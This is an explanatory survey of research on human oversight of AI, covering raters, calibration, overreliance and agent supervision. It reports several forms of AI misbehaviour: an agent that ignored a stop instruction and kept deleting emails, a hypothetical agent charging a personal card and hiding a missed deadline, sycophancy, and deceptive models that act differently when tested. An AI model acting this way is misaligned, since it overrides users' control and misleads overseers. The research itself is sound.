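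They then ran an experiment in which outside knowledge would help little. Each of 192 participants answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The model's original answers were right for three of the four, and participants knew that it was usually but not always correct. Participants were right 55 per cent of the time before talking to the model and 71 per cent afterwards. Anyone who had accepted all the model's original answers would have scored 75 per cent.

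Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no clear difference to their overall accuracy, although it helped when the model was wrong. However, this group's stated confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. Offering a £6 bonus for good questioning had no measurable effect.

Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model happened to argue for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or did both. Some people can therefore cross-examine a model successfully, but not often enough to make up for the times they talked themselves out of a correct answer. In a second experiment, people who researched a model's answers online became more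 confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues point out that human-computer interaction researchers had studied such biases widely, while scalable oversight researchers had rarely done so. This is a more specific version of the complaint about neglected HCI research, made by people who work on oversight. Irving and Askell had discussed human biases in 2019, but few researchers had tested how these biases affect people who already know which answer the model prefers.

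### Language models in place of human judges

Irving and Askell had wanted people to play the role of AI systems that did not yet exist, but within about five years many oversight researchers were using AI systems in place of people. In 2024, for example, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate and several alternatives on a wide range of tasks, using weak language models to judge the arguments of stronger ones.

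Researchers use models instead of people to judge debates partly because models are cheaper and faster, which are also reasons to prefer benchmarks to user studies. They can also choose a judge that is slightly or much weaker than the debaters and study how oversight changes as the gap grows. Many researchers expect people to have a smaller role in judging anyway, as AI overtakes human raters on most tasks. If they are right, studying the limits of today's raters may seem like a poor use of time.

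Using a weak model in place of a person has its own problems, because the two make different mistakes. Ahmed, Sahai and Leong, in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, asked 14 language models to assess feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The models accepted more than 96 per cent of the correct feedback but caught less than 25 per cent of the incorrect feedback. An oversight method that works with such a lenient judge may fail with a suspicious one, or vice versa.

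Adding more AI judges does not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a study from Apple, measures how many independent judges a panel of models is equivalent to. By the usual formula for correlated samples, nine judges are equivalent to only two independent ones if the average correlation between their errors is about 0.44. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the loss. Human raters share biases too, as in the example of the two medicines, but their biases may differ from those of the models. That is the main practical argument for keeping people involved when AI is more accurate on average.

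### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

A team at Google DeepMind tested the argument with human raters. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the team had results, Bridgers (2024) called designing help for raters "a human-AI interaction problem". Bridgers, who trained in cognitive science, explained that an assistant can raise raters' average accuracy and still make them less accurate on the cases it gets wrong. The team wanted raters to use good help without giving up their own judgement.

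Jain and colleagues built an AI checker and ran it on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to users. For each sentence, three trained fact-checkers had decided whether it was accurate, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. The AI checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict. For instance, if 20 of 33 remaining runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 61 per cent.

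The AI checker judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly. The human raters, 475 people recruited online, were right 75.1 per cent of the time as individuals and 80.6 per cent by majority vote. However, on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, while the majority of raters was right 71.3 per cent of the time. When people decided these sentences and the checker decided the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent. This is complementarity, meaning that people and AI together did better than either alone.

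The improvement amounts to about 30 sentences. The same figures imply that the AI checker made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them among the 1,638 sentences on which it was more confident. No person would look at those sentences under this arrangement, so more than half of the checker's mistakes would go uncorrected, including any that a dishonest system might state with confidence.

The team next looked for a way to help people with the 280 difficult sentences, even though the AI did worse on these than people did. The team compared ten groups of raters, one without help and nine that saw different parts of the checker's output. The table shows the percentage accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups.

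| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86 | about 45 | 69.8 |

Jain and colleagues report all of these figures except the 45 per cent, which follows from the others. Raters who saw everything did best when the AI was right but much worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Quotations without the AI's conclusion were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing reports, a simple form of debate, avoided overreliance but did not improve accuracy, perhaps because raters had twice as much text to read and ignored it.

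The verdict most likely caused overreliance because accepting a verdict that comes with reasons takes less work than checking it. Quotations leave the rater to reach a conclusion, and they may be sound evidence even if the AI has misread them. The verdict was also unreliable on these sentences, which the team had selected because the AI was unsure about them. The harm was not statistically clear when raters saw the verdict alone, but it was when the verdict came with reasoning or a confidence score, which may have made it seem better founded.

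The experiment did not record how raters reached their decisions, so this explanation is partly conjecture. However, the experiment does show that two simple remedies failed. The screen warned raters in several places that the AI's output could be misleading. In a separate test, raters could also earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were at least 80 per cent accurate, but those who saw the full output still relied on it too much.

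The team then collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5 per cent of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an accuracy of 91.3 per cent, the best result in the study. But the team had opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, so some of the improvement over 89.3 per cent may have come from practice.

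A later round makes that more likely. Raters had become more experienced, and their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent on the whole set. Combining their unassisted ratings with the AI's gave 90.3 per cent. The quotations no longer made a measurable difference, probably because experienced raters had learned to find good evidence for themselves. Showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made raters less accurate than they were without help, probably because a wrong verdict could still mislead them.

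Lieberman complained that short tests are unfair to software that learns about its user. Here the problem was reversed because the user was learning, and a short test made the software look more useful than it would be a few weeks later. A developer who had stopped testing after the first rounds might have added a form of help that experienced raters did not need.

The team chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences on which it measured the 89.3 and 91.3 per cent results, so the method might do slightly worse on new ones. The method also depends on the model's calibration. If the AI had been equally confident about its right and wrong answers, the team could not have used its confidence to choose which sentences people should check.

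### Harder tasks and better models

Calibration was a serious obstacle in the follow-up study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The study applied similar methods to 1,886 questions that covered specialist knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and the detection of deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 people recruited online provided the human answers.

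On the test questions, the AI was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the majority of people were right 49.9 per cent of the time. The best combination reached 69.3 per cent, a gain of 0.4 percentage points that the study was far too small to distinguish from chance. There was also less to gain than in the fact-checking study, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions. Even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached about 78 per cent.

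The results for deception matter most for alignment. People were better at spotting manipulation and familiar patterns of fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. A combined system should be able to use this difference. But on these tasks the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so the system had no basis for deciding when to ask a person.

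Xu and colleagues also tried dividing each question into smaller ones and sending people the parts the AI was unsure about. This helped with long documents and factual searches, but not at all with deception. Given a conversation about gardening, the AI produced smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the assistant in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to report it. Experts might have done better than these participants, but they would probably have had less to add if the AI had been stronger.

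### Sampura Research

In 2026 Jain and Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee, founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit that studies complementarity for scalable oversight. They announced an $11 million grant from Coefficient Giving, with $7 million for the first year and $4 million pledged. Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) instead gives $6.5 million raised and $4.2 million pledged. Jain had first asked for a small grant to cover research expenses, and the funder encouraged a more ambitious proposal.

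The founders say they left Google DeepMind to pursue the work at a scale impossible inside a larger laboratory. Bloomberg reports that the combined system's modest advantage over AI alone had discouraged some of Jain's colleagues. Jain, who had seen the same experiments, thought that the team had only begun to explore the approach and that a gain of a few points justified more work. When the others disagreed, he left the team and continued the research in his spare time, paying for some of the computing himself. He left the company in May 2026.

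For its first six months, Sampura plans to concentrate on what it calls judges, which are people, AI systems or combinations of the two that assess whether an AI has behaved correctly and as intended. A public leaderboard will compare them. Sampura then wants AI companies to use the best judges in training, evaluation and monitoring. The founders argue that too many researchers have replaced human judges with language models, and that people will have complementary strengths for many years. Human oversight would also add a layer of protection that does not fail in the same cases as the AI.

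Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, objects to relying on general benchmarks. She points out that regulators test a drug for a particular illness, dose and type of patient, rather than approving it as safe for everything. The fact-checking results give her objection some support, since a method that gained 3.6 points on that task gained almost nothing on a broader set.

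Other critics have asked how a leaderboard can score judgements on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether a chatbot is culturally biased or encourages unhealthy dependence. A team that keeps adjusting its judges to score higher may also exploit flaws in the scoring, a problem RLHF already has with imperfect rewards. And a better judge can help a company train a more capable model as easily as a safer one. The founders intend to favour safety, but they also want their methods to work on ordinary tests of capability.

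A deeper objection is that a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a panel of people would decide, making it unnecessary to ask them. Jain's former colleagues at Google DeepMind answered that someone would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate, and that people's values change. Their answer justifies occasionally checking the AI's predictions against real people, but it does not establish that people should judge individual outputs during training, the role Sampura hopes to preserve.

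The founders' most immediate difficulty is technical. According to Bloomberg, their judge might call on a person when its AI component is unsure, but Jain's own follow-up study found that the AI's uncertainty failed as a signal in cases of deception. Xu and colleagues propose looking for signs of error inside the model instead of relying on its stated confidence. Jain and Jacob accept that AI may be the best judge of AI, and their leaderboard will include judges with no human component.

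## How far users should rely on AI

Users judge AI outputs too, and unlike raters they suffer the consequences of their own mistakes. They cannot check every answer, so they have to decide which ones to accept. Human factors researchers studied this decision among pilots and plant operators, HCI researchers later studied it among people taking advice from AI, and alignment researchers took it up last.

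### Misuse, disuse and trust

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two ways operators misjudge how far to rely on automation. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead operators to monitor it badly. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. A common cause of disuse is an alarm that often sounds for no reason because its designers did not consider how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm detects 99 per cent of faults but also sounds on 1 per cent of healthy flights. In 100,000 flights it will sound 99 times for a real fault and 999 times when there is none, so it is understandable, though still a mistake, for a pilot to start ignoring it.

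Parasuraman and Riley also used "abuse" to mean automating a job without regard for the people who must work with the result. The operator is then left with only what the machine cannot do, which Licklider complained about in 1960.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on why people rely on machines too much or too little. In one case, the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not step in. In another, paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. The two often go together, but an operator may trust a system and have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it because the workload is too high.

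"Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance" (2004) describes three ways in which trust can fit a system's abilities. Calibration is the overall match between trust and ability. Resolution is how far trust changes when ability changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments, as when someone trusts a chatbot to correct grammar but not to cite court cases. A user can be well calibrated overall and still have poor resolution, trusting good and bad answers equally.

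A trusting disposition does not necessarily make people rely too much on automation. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures in one condition, against 18.7 per cent for people who scored low. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using, but call for more research.

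### Which answers to check

Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 answers. Fifty are each 95 per cent likely to be right, and the other fifty are each 65 per cent likely. The user has time to check 50 answers and corrects every error found.

| Answers the user checks | Errors left, on average | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80% |
| The 50 reliable ones | 17.5 | 82.5% |
| A random 50 | 10 | 90% |
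| The 50 doubtful ones | 2.5 | 97.5% |

The chatbot is equally accurate in every row. In the last three, the user also does the same amount of work, so those rows differ only in whether the user knows where to look.

Good calibration does not guarantee that users know which answers to check. Researchers often measure calibration by expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose 95 per cent of one half of a chatbot's answers are correct, and 65 per cent of the other half. If the chatbot stated those figures as its confidence in each half, its calibration error would be zero. The error would also be zero if it stated 80 per cent confidence in every answer, but its users could then do no better than check answers at random.

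Even the more informative chatbot helps only if users can see how confident it is in each answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) recommends that every benchmark report calibration next to accuracy, but notes that even a perfectly calibrated model is of limited use if the interface limits what reaches the user. If the chatbot writes all 100 answers in the same assured tone, the user again has to choose at random which ones to check.

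Checking also takes time, so some overreliance is worth accepting. If a check takes ten minutes and an uncaught error wastes an hour, checking a doubtful answer with a 35 per cent chance of error is worthwhile because it saves 21 minutes on average, while checking a reliable one with a 5 per cent chance saves only three. This is much like Horvitz's rule for when a machine should ask or act, except that the user applies it to the machine.

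### Explanations and forced thinking

Many AI researchers hoped that explanations would help users spot an AI's mistakes, since a bad answer should come with a bad reason. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, presented at CHI in 2021, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed a flaw in the earlier studies they examined. Explanations had brought people's accuracy closer to the AI's, but the AI was so much more accurate than the people that it would have done better alone than with their help.

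Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the recommendation.

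People and AI together beat either alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for people working alone. Adding an explanation of the AI's choice gave 88 per cent, and explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either. They made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Book reviews were a partial exception, because people who saw the explanation did better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews were obvious, so people had learned to rely on it less.

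The AI was usually less confident when it was wrong. In each set of 50 reviews it made eight mistakes, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. Someone who checked only those 25 and corrected every mistake would have scored 98 per cent. Participants could not be expected to do that, since they misjudged some reviews on their own, but the gap between 89 and 98 per cent suggests how much useful information was left unused. Bansal and colleagues tried to use this information by showing arguments for both answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on the doubtful reviews, as intended, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

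In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people were not reading the AI's explanations closely. Thinking through each one is tiring, so people may rely on a general impression of the AI instead. Doctors have used checklists and pauses to interrupt this kind of habit, and the researchers adapted the idea in three designs. In the first, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

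The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. The table shows what people did when the AI was wrong.

| | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion with a simple explanation | 64% | 8% |
| Any of the three forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
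| No AI | – | 49% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people with no AI. Across all the meals, people picked the right ingredient about as often with the forcing designs (57 per cent) as with simple explanations (56 per cent), which implies that forcing made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right.

Although sometimes cited as evidence for making people decide first, the experiment supports this only weakly, because the figures pool all three designs and the researchers found no significant differences among them. People who enjoy effortful thinking tended to gain more from the designs. People did worst on cases the AI got wrong when they liked and trusted the system most, so a company that chooses its interface by asking users what they prefer may end up with one that encourages overreliance.

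### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23.

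The average includes both gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One team had used the same kind of interface on two tasks, with AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each. People classifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If they are right, user calibration will be hardest to achieve when the AI is more capable than the person overseeing it, which is the situation that concerns alignment researchers most.

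Human-AI combinations also did worse than the better partner on decisions, by 0.27. On creative tasks, such as producing text or images, they did better by 0.19, though that gain by itself could have been due to chance. Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues advised researchers to pay less attention to both. They were more interested in dividing the work so that the AI does only the parts it is better at, but just three of the 106 experiments had tested a division fixed in advance.

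Most of these experiments used older AI that picks from a list of labels. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly older, non-generative | Generative only |
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
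| People with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern held after a change of technology and in an almost entirely new set of studies. In the newer studies, though, people who saw an explanation gained more from the AI, and dividing the work was associated with better results. The studies differed in many other ways, so these associations do not prove that explanations now work. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, which they describe as a sanity check.

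The comparison with the better partner also rests on a small part of the evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis included a measurement of the AI working alone. Most experimenters had asked whether AI helps people, a reasonable question for an HCI researcher or an employer. Someone deciding whether a person should stay involved also needs the comparison with the better partner, though this standard is demanding because people often learn which partner was better only after the experiment.

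### What chatbot users believe

A chatbot makes it harder for users to decide how far to rely on its answers, because it rarely displays a confidence score and can explain anything fluently. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well users can judge from the text whether an answer is right. They recorded the probability that a model assigned to its own answer, then showed participants only the answer and the model's explanation and asked them to estimate how likely the answer was to be right. The study had 301 participants and used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions and a version of GPT-4o for trivia.

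Participants generally overestimated the accuracy of the models' multiple-choice answers. This may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and the models got only about half of those right, while people used to ordinary questions had reason to expect higher accuracy.

That excuse does not apply to the second result, which concerns telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60. In the earlier example of 100 answers, someone who knew exactly which half was doubtful would score 0.73. Someone who scored 0.59 would find about 35 of the 50 doubtful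 answers and reach about 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for checking at random.

Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors. Participants trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, participants' judgements were better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

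Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. Participants chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of those same questions. They had learned when to doubt the model but did not know enough to find the right answer. The example of 100 answers assumed that every check fixes the error, which was far from true for these participants. A user with a search engine or a colleague to ask might have done better.

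Other experiments confirm that wording strongly affects reliance. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) compares people in an earlier study with language models simulating users. On college mathematics, people relied on 90.1 per cent of strongly worded answers, 58.5 per cent of moderately worded ones and 14.6 per cent of weakly worded ones. Four simulated users relied on only 37 to 74 per cent of the strongly worded answers. A company that tested its chatbot's tone on simulated users would therefore underestimate how much a confident tone sways people. Simulation is attractive for the same reasons that led oversight researchers to replace human judges with models, and it has a similar weakness.

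Asking users how much they trust a chatbot is also a poor substitute. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a survey of software engineers, most respondents reported some caution about using a model's output directly, but about half said they often or very often turned to a model before documentation or colleagues. These answers fit Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

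### How to measure reliance

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that measuring overreliance should become central to research on language models. The simplest existing measure is how often people agree with the AI, but this counts people who would have given the same answer anyway. Another is how often people switch to the AI's answer after giving their own. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance people move from their first guess towards the AI's figure. Someone who guesses 100, sees the AI's figure of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5.

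All of these measures need a clear moment when the AI gives advice. There is no such moment when a person drafts a letter with a chatbot over twenty turns. They may keep one paragraph, rewrite another and adopt the structure without noticing. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the model's text remains in the final version, how often users look at sources, and whether users achieve what they wanted, which may have to be measured weeks later.

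Ibrahim and colleagues also propose defining overreliance by its outcome: a user overrelies if they rely on the model and do not get the result they wanted. Researchers then do not have to decide what the correct answer is to a question about a career or a marriage. But this definition treats bad luck as a bad decision. A user who accepts an answer that is 95 per cent likely to be right, when checking it would take longer than it is worth, has decided sensibly even if the answer turns out to be wrong. The usual definition of overreliance, accepting a wrong output, has the same problem. Researchers can avoid it by comparing how often users rely on answers of different reliability, another measure that Ibrahim and colleagues suggest.

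Planted errors make that comparison easier. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which researchers inserted plausible misinformation into a chatbot's answers. Participants could also use a search engine. The researchers recorded what participants did, which a benchmark does not measure, and how much of the misinformation reached their finished work.

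Ibrahim and colleagues concede that there is little direct evidence of widespread harm from overreliance on language models, and attribute this partly to a lack of good measures. They may be right, which is a reason to run more studies like the one with planted errors, but a lack of good measures is not evidence of harm.

### What alignment researchers measured instead

Staff of OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote the 2025 paper, so by then the subject had reached organisations that work on alignment. In the same year, Jain and colleagues cited both Parasuraman and Riley and Lee and See in their study of paid raters. Lee and See's review was by then more than twenty years old, but chatbots have been widely used only since late 2022, so for users the delay is closer to three years. In the meantime, alignment researchers studied several properties of models, some of which matter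 more to users than others.

Better confidence scores would help users who can see them decide how far to rely on a model. Steyvers and colleagues cite work from 2022 and 2023, including OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which found that the probabilities models assign to multiple-choice answers match their accuracy reasonably well. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Overconfidence is the more dangerous error, and it is worst on the hard tasks that users are least able to judge for themselves.

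Researchers who study honesty examine whether a model's statements match what it internally represents as true. Users need this match to rely on a model's word, but it does not cover everything they infer from an answer. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, a longer explanation raised people's confidence even though it need not have contained anything false.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, is the property that most directly concerns users. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF can make it worse, and warn that people may take an agreeable answer as confirmation. Sycophancy can do more damage than a model's overall accuracy suggests, because it removes the value of a second opinion. Suppose a user is right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and a model is independently right 80 per cent of the time. When the two agree, they are right about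 90 per cent of the time, so agreement is a good reason for confidence. If the model just repeats the user's view, they always agree and are right 70 per cent of the time.

In a typical test of sycophancy, researchers tell the model what the user believes and record whether its answer changes. They don't record whether the user becomes more confident, stops checking or acts on the answer. Researchers would need participants to measure these effects, and they could combine the test with planted errors by having the chatbot endorse some of the participants' own mistakes.

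In their safety reports, AI companies also favor testing the model. According to AllSides' *This is our last day together* (2024), OpenAI had seen users form emotional relationships with GPT-4o, a model that can speak aloud, and its 2024 report on the model warned of "over-reliance and dependence". In 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which supplements the company's report on the model's safety and capabilities, introduced a test called Emotional Reliance. Another language model checks whether the chatbot's replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence.

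OpenAI's *GPT-Live*, the system card for a later voice model, includes a similar test. The new model scored 0.91 on emotional reliance, up from 0.72 for the previous voice system. The prompts were synthetic and deliberately difficult, and OpenAI cautions that the scores are not a guide to safety across all real use. The improvement shows that the model's replies followed the rules more often, but because the test scored only replies, it does not show whether users became less dependent.

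These tests also cover only one kind of reliance. Someone can depend on a chatbot for company but distrust its legal advice, or believe all its tax advice without feeling attached to it. A test of factual overreliance would have to measure how often users accept wrong answers, as Buçinca and colleagues did in a study that used pictures of meals.

Model specifications, in which companies set out how their models should behave, could not fill this gap. A specification can require a model to admit uncertainty, and developers can test whether it does, but they need experiments with users to find out whether people notice the admission and act on it.

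### When the system misleads deliberately

Some alignment researchers would object that all this work assumes the model isn't deceptive. Checking the answers that look doubtful protects a user only if they contain most of the model's errors. A deceptive model would present false answers as confidently as its best ones. If five of the 50 answers that seem reliable in the earlier example were deliberately false, a user who checked only the 50 doubtful ones would find none of the five. A better record on the other answers would also give the user less reason to look for them.

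Research on trust also considers motives. Lee and See describe three bases for trust in automation: performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how it works), and purpose (why someone built it). They connect purpose with whether a trusted party has a motive to lie, an idea from studies of trust between people. In automation, however, they use purpose to mean the designer's intentions, and they expect operators to trust a machine to pursue the goals it was designed for. Alignment researchers worry about models that, unlike an autopilot, have goals apart from their designers', and human factors research offers no method for detecting such models.

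Testing the model beforehand may not show how far users can rely on it either, because the model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. In September 2026, OpenAI revised *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. If the developer cannot be sure the model is reliable, an ordinary user is unlikely to be able to tell from a conversation.

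The objection is therefore right that calibrated trust cannot replace research on whether models deceive. But users' habits still matter, because a lie does harm only if someone acts on it, and people who accept any fluent answer are easier to deceive than people who sometimes check. Most wrong answers that users get today are also probably ordinary errors, and the earlier findings apply to those.

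Users could guard against both by reserving some checks for answers that look reliable. In the example, a user could check 40 of the doubtful answers and a random ten of the others. If the model is honest, this lowers average accuracy from 97.5 to 94.5 per cent. If five of the apparently reliable answers are lies, the user has about a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one, which would be good reason to distrust the rest. Few people would check ten answers they already believe, so this may be a job for auditors or the companies. The calculation assumes that the check is independent of the model, which rules out asking the same chatbot whether it was telling the truth.

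## Supervising agents through the interface

An AI agent can edit files, send messages and spend money while its user is doing something else. The user therefore needs to see what the agent plans and does, judge the result, and stop or reverse an action that goes wrong.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway. She saw this and told it to stop, but it carried on. The software did not enforce her instruction, which was only a sentence for the model to interpret.

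### What the user has to see and control

In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described two gulfs between a person and a computer. The gulf of execution lies between what the person wants and the input the system needs. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system has done and what the person can tell about it. Someone who wants to delete a paragraph has to find the right command and then check that the right paragraph is gone.

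Users can describe the outcome they want to an agent in ordinary words, which seems to narrow the gulf of execution, but they no longer choose the operations that produce that outcome. Terry and colleagues therefore divide alignment during use into specification (what the AI should do), process (how it should do it) and evaluation (whether the user can verify and understand the result). They add a "process gulf" to Norman's gulfs of execution and evaluation, because people and machines may reach the same outcome by very different methods. For example, an image generator starts from random noise, unlike a human painter.

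An agent can check its interpretation of a request before, during or after the work. When mistakes are easy to fix, showing the user a finished draft is often the quickest way to find out what they meant. Terry and colleagues recommend checking beforehand when an action is costly, unsafe or irreversible. They also describe a spreadsheet tool that translates its generated code into plain steps. The user edits the steps and the tool writes new code from them, so someone who cannot program can correct the method.

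*SPEAR*, by Tao Long and Lydia Chilton of Columbia University, keeps these three parts and adds adaptation (what an agent carries over from earlier tasks) and recalibration (how people adjust their trust and habits). It illustrates all five with a user in New York who asks an agent for an "affordable and convenient" flight to a conference near Washington.

During specification, the agent proposes a flight from LaGuardia under $400, leaving between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., and the user replies that Kennedy airport is fine if it saves at least $100. The process goes wrong at payment, when the company account has expired and the agent uses the personal card saved on the booking page, reporting only that the flight is booked. The user authorised the booking but did not agree to pay for it personally. Evaluation fails if the agent confirms the flight without mentioning that it lands 30 minutes after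 the user's deadline. A better message would give the arrival time and offer to search for earlier flights.

The other two problems develop over several trips. If the agent saves the $100 trade-off as a default, it may keep choosing Kennedy when the user would rather have a shorter journey to the airport. After some successful bookings, the user may start reading only the summary and let the agent book anything under $400 without asking. That is sensible only if the agent reliably handles whatever the summary leaves out.

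*SPEAR* is a position paper without an experiment, so it cannot show how often such failures occur or whether the proposed remedies work. The payment example is still useful because a benchmark that checked only whether the agent booked a suitable flight would count it as a success.

### Watching a machine that usually works

Human factors researchers had studied this division of control since the 1970s. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were working on remotely controlled undersea vehicles at MIT, set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest levels the person decides, perhaps with a list of options from the computer. At one of the middle levels the computer acts only if the person approves, and at the next it acts unless the person stops it in time. At the top level the computer decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone. A single step on this scale can greatly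 change the person's job. If the person steps away, a system that needs approval stops, while one that only allows a veto carries out every action unchecked.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why people monitor reliable machines badly. Automation leaves the operator to watch for rare failures, and even a motivated person cannot watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. The operator also loses the practice needed to take over when the machine fails, which is likely to be the hardest part of the job. A more reliable machine makes both problems worse. Bainbridge thought that an automatic alarm would have to do the watching, but asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working.

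*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found similar lapses in people supervising a coding agent. One of its co-authors is Pattie Maes, who had argued for software agents against Shneiderman in 1997. In the experiment, 36 people each received six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct on some tasks, visibly failed a set of checks on others, and on the rest had a silent defect, meaning a mistake that passed the checks.

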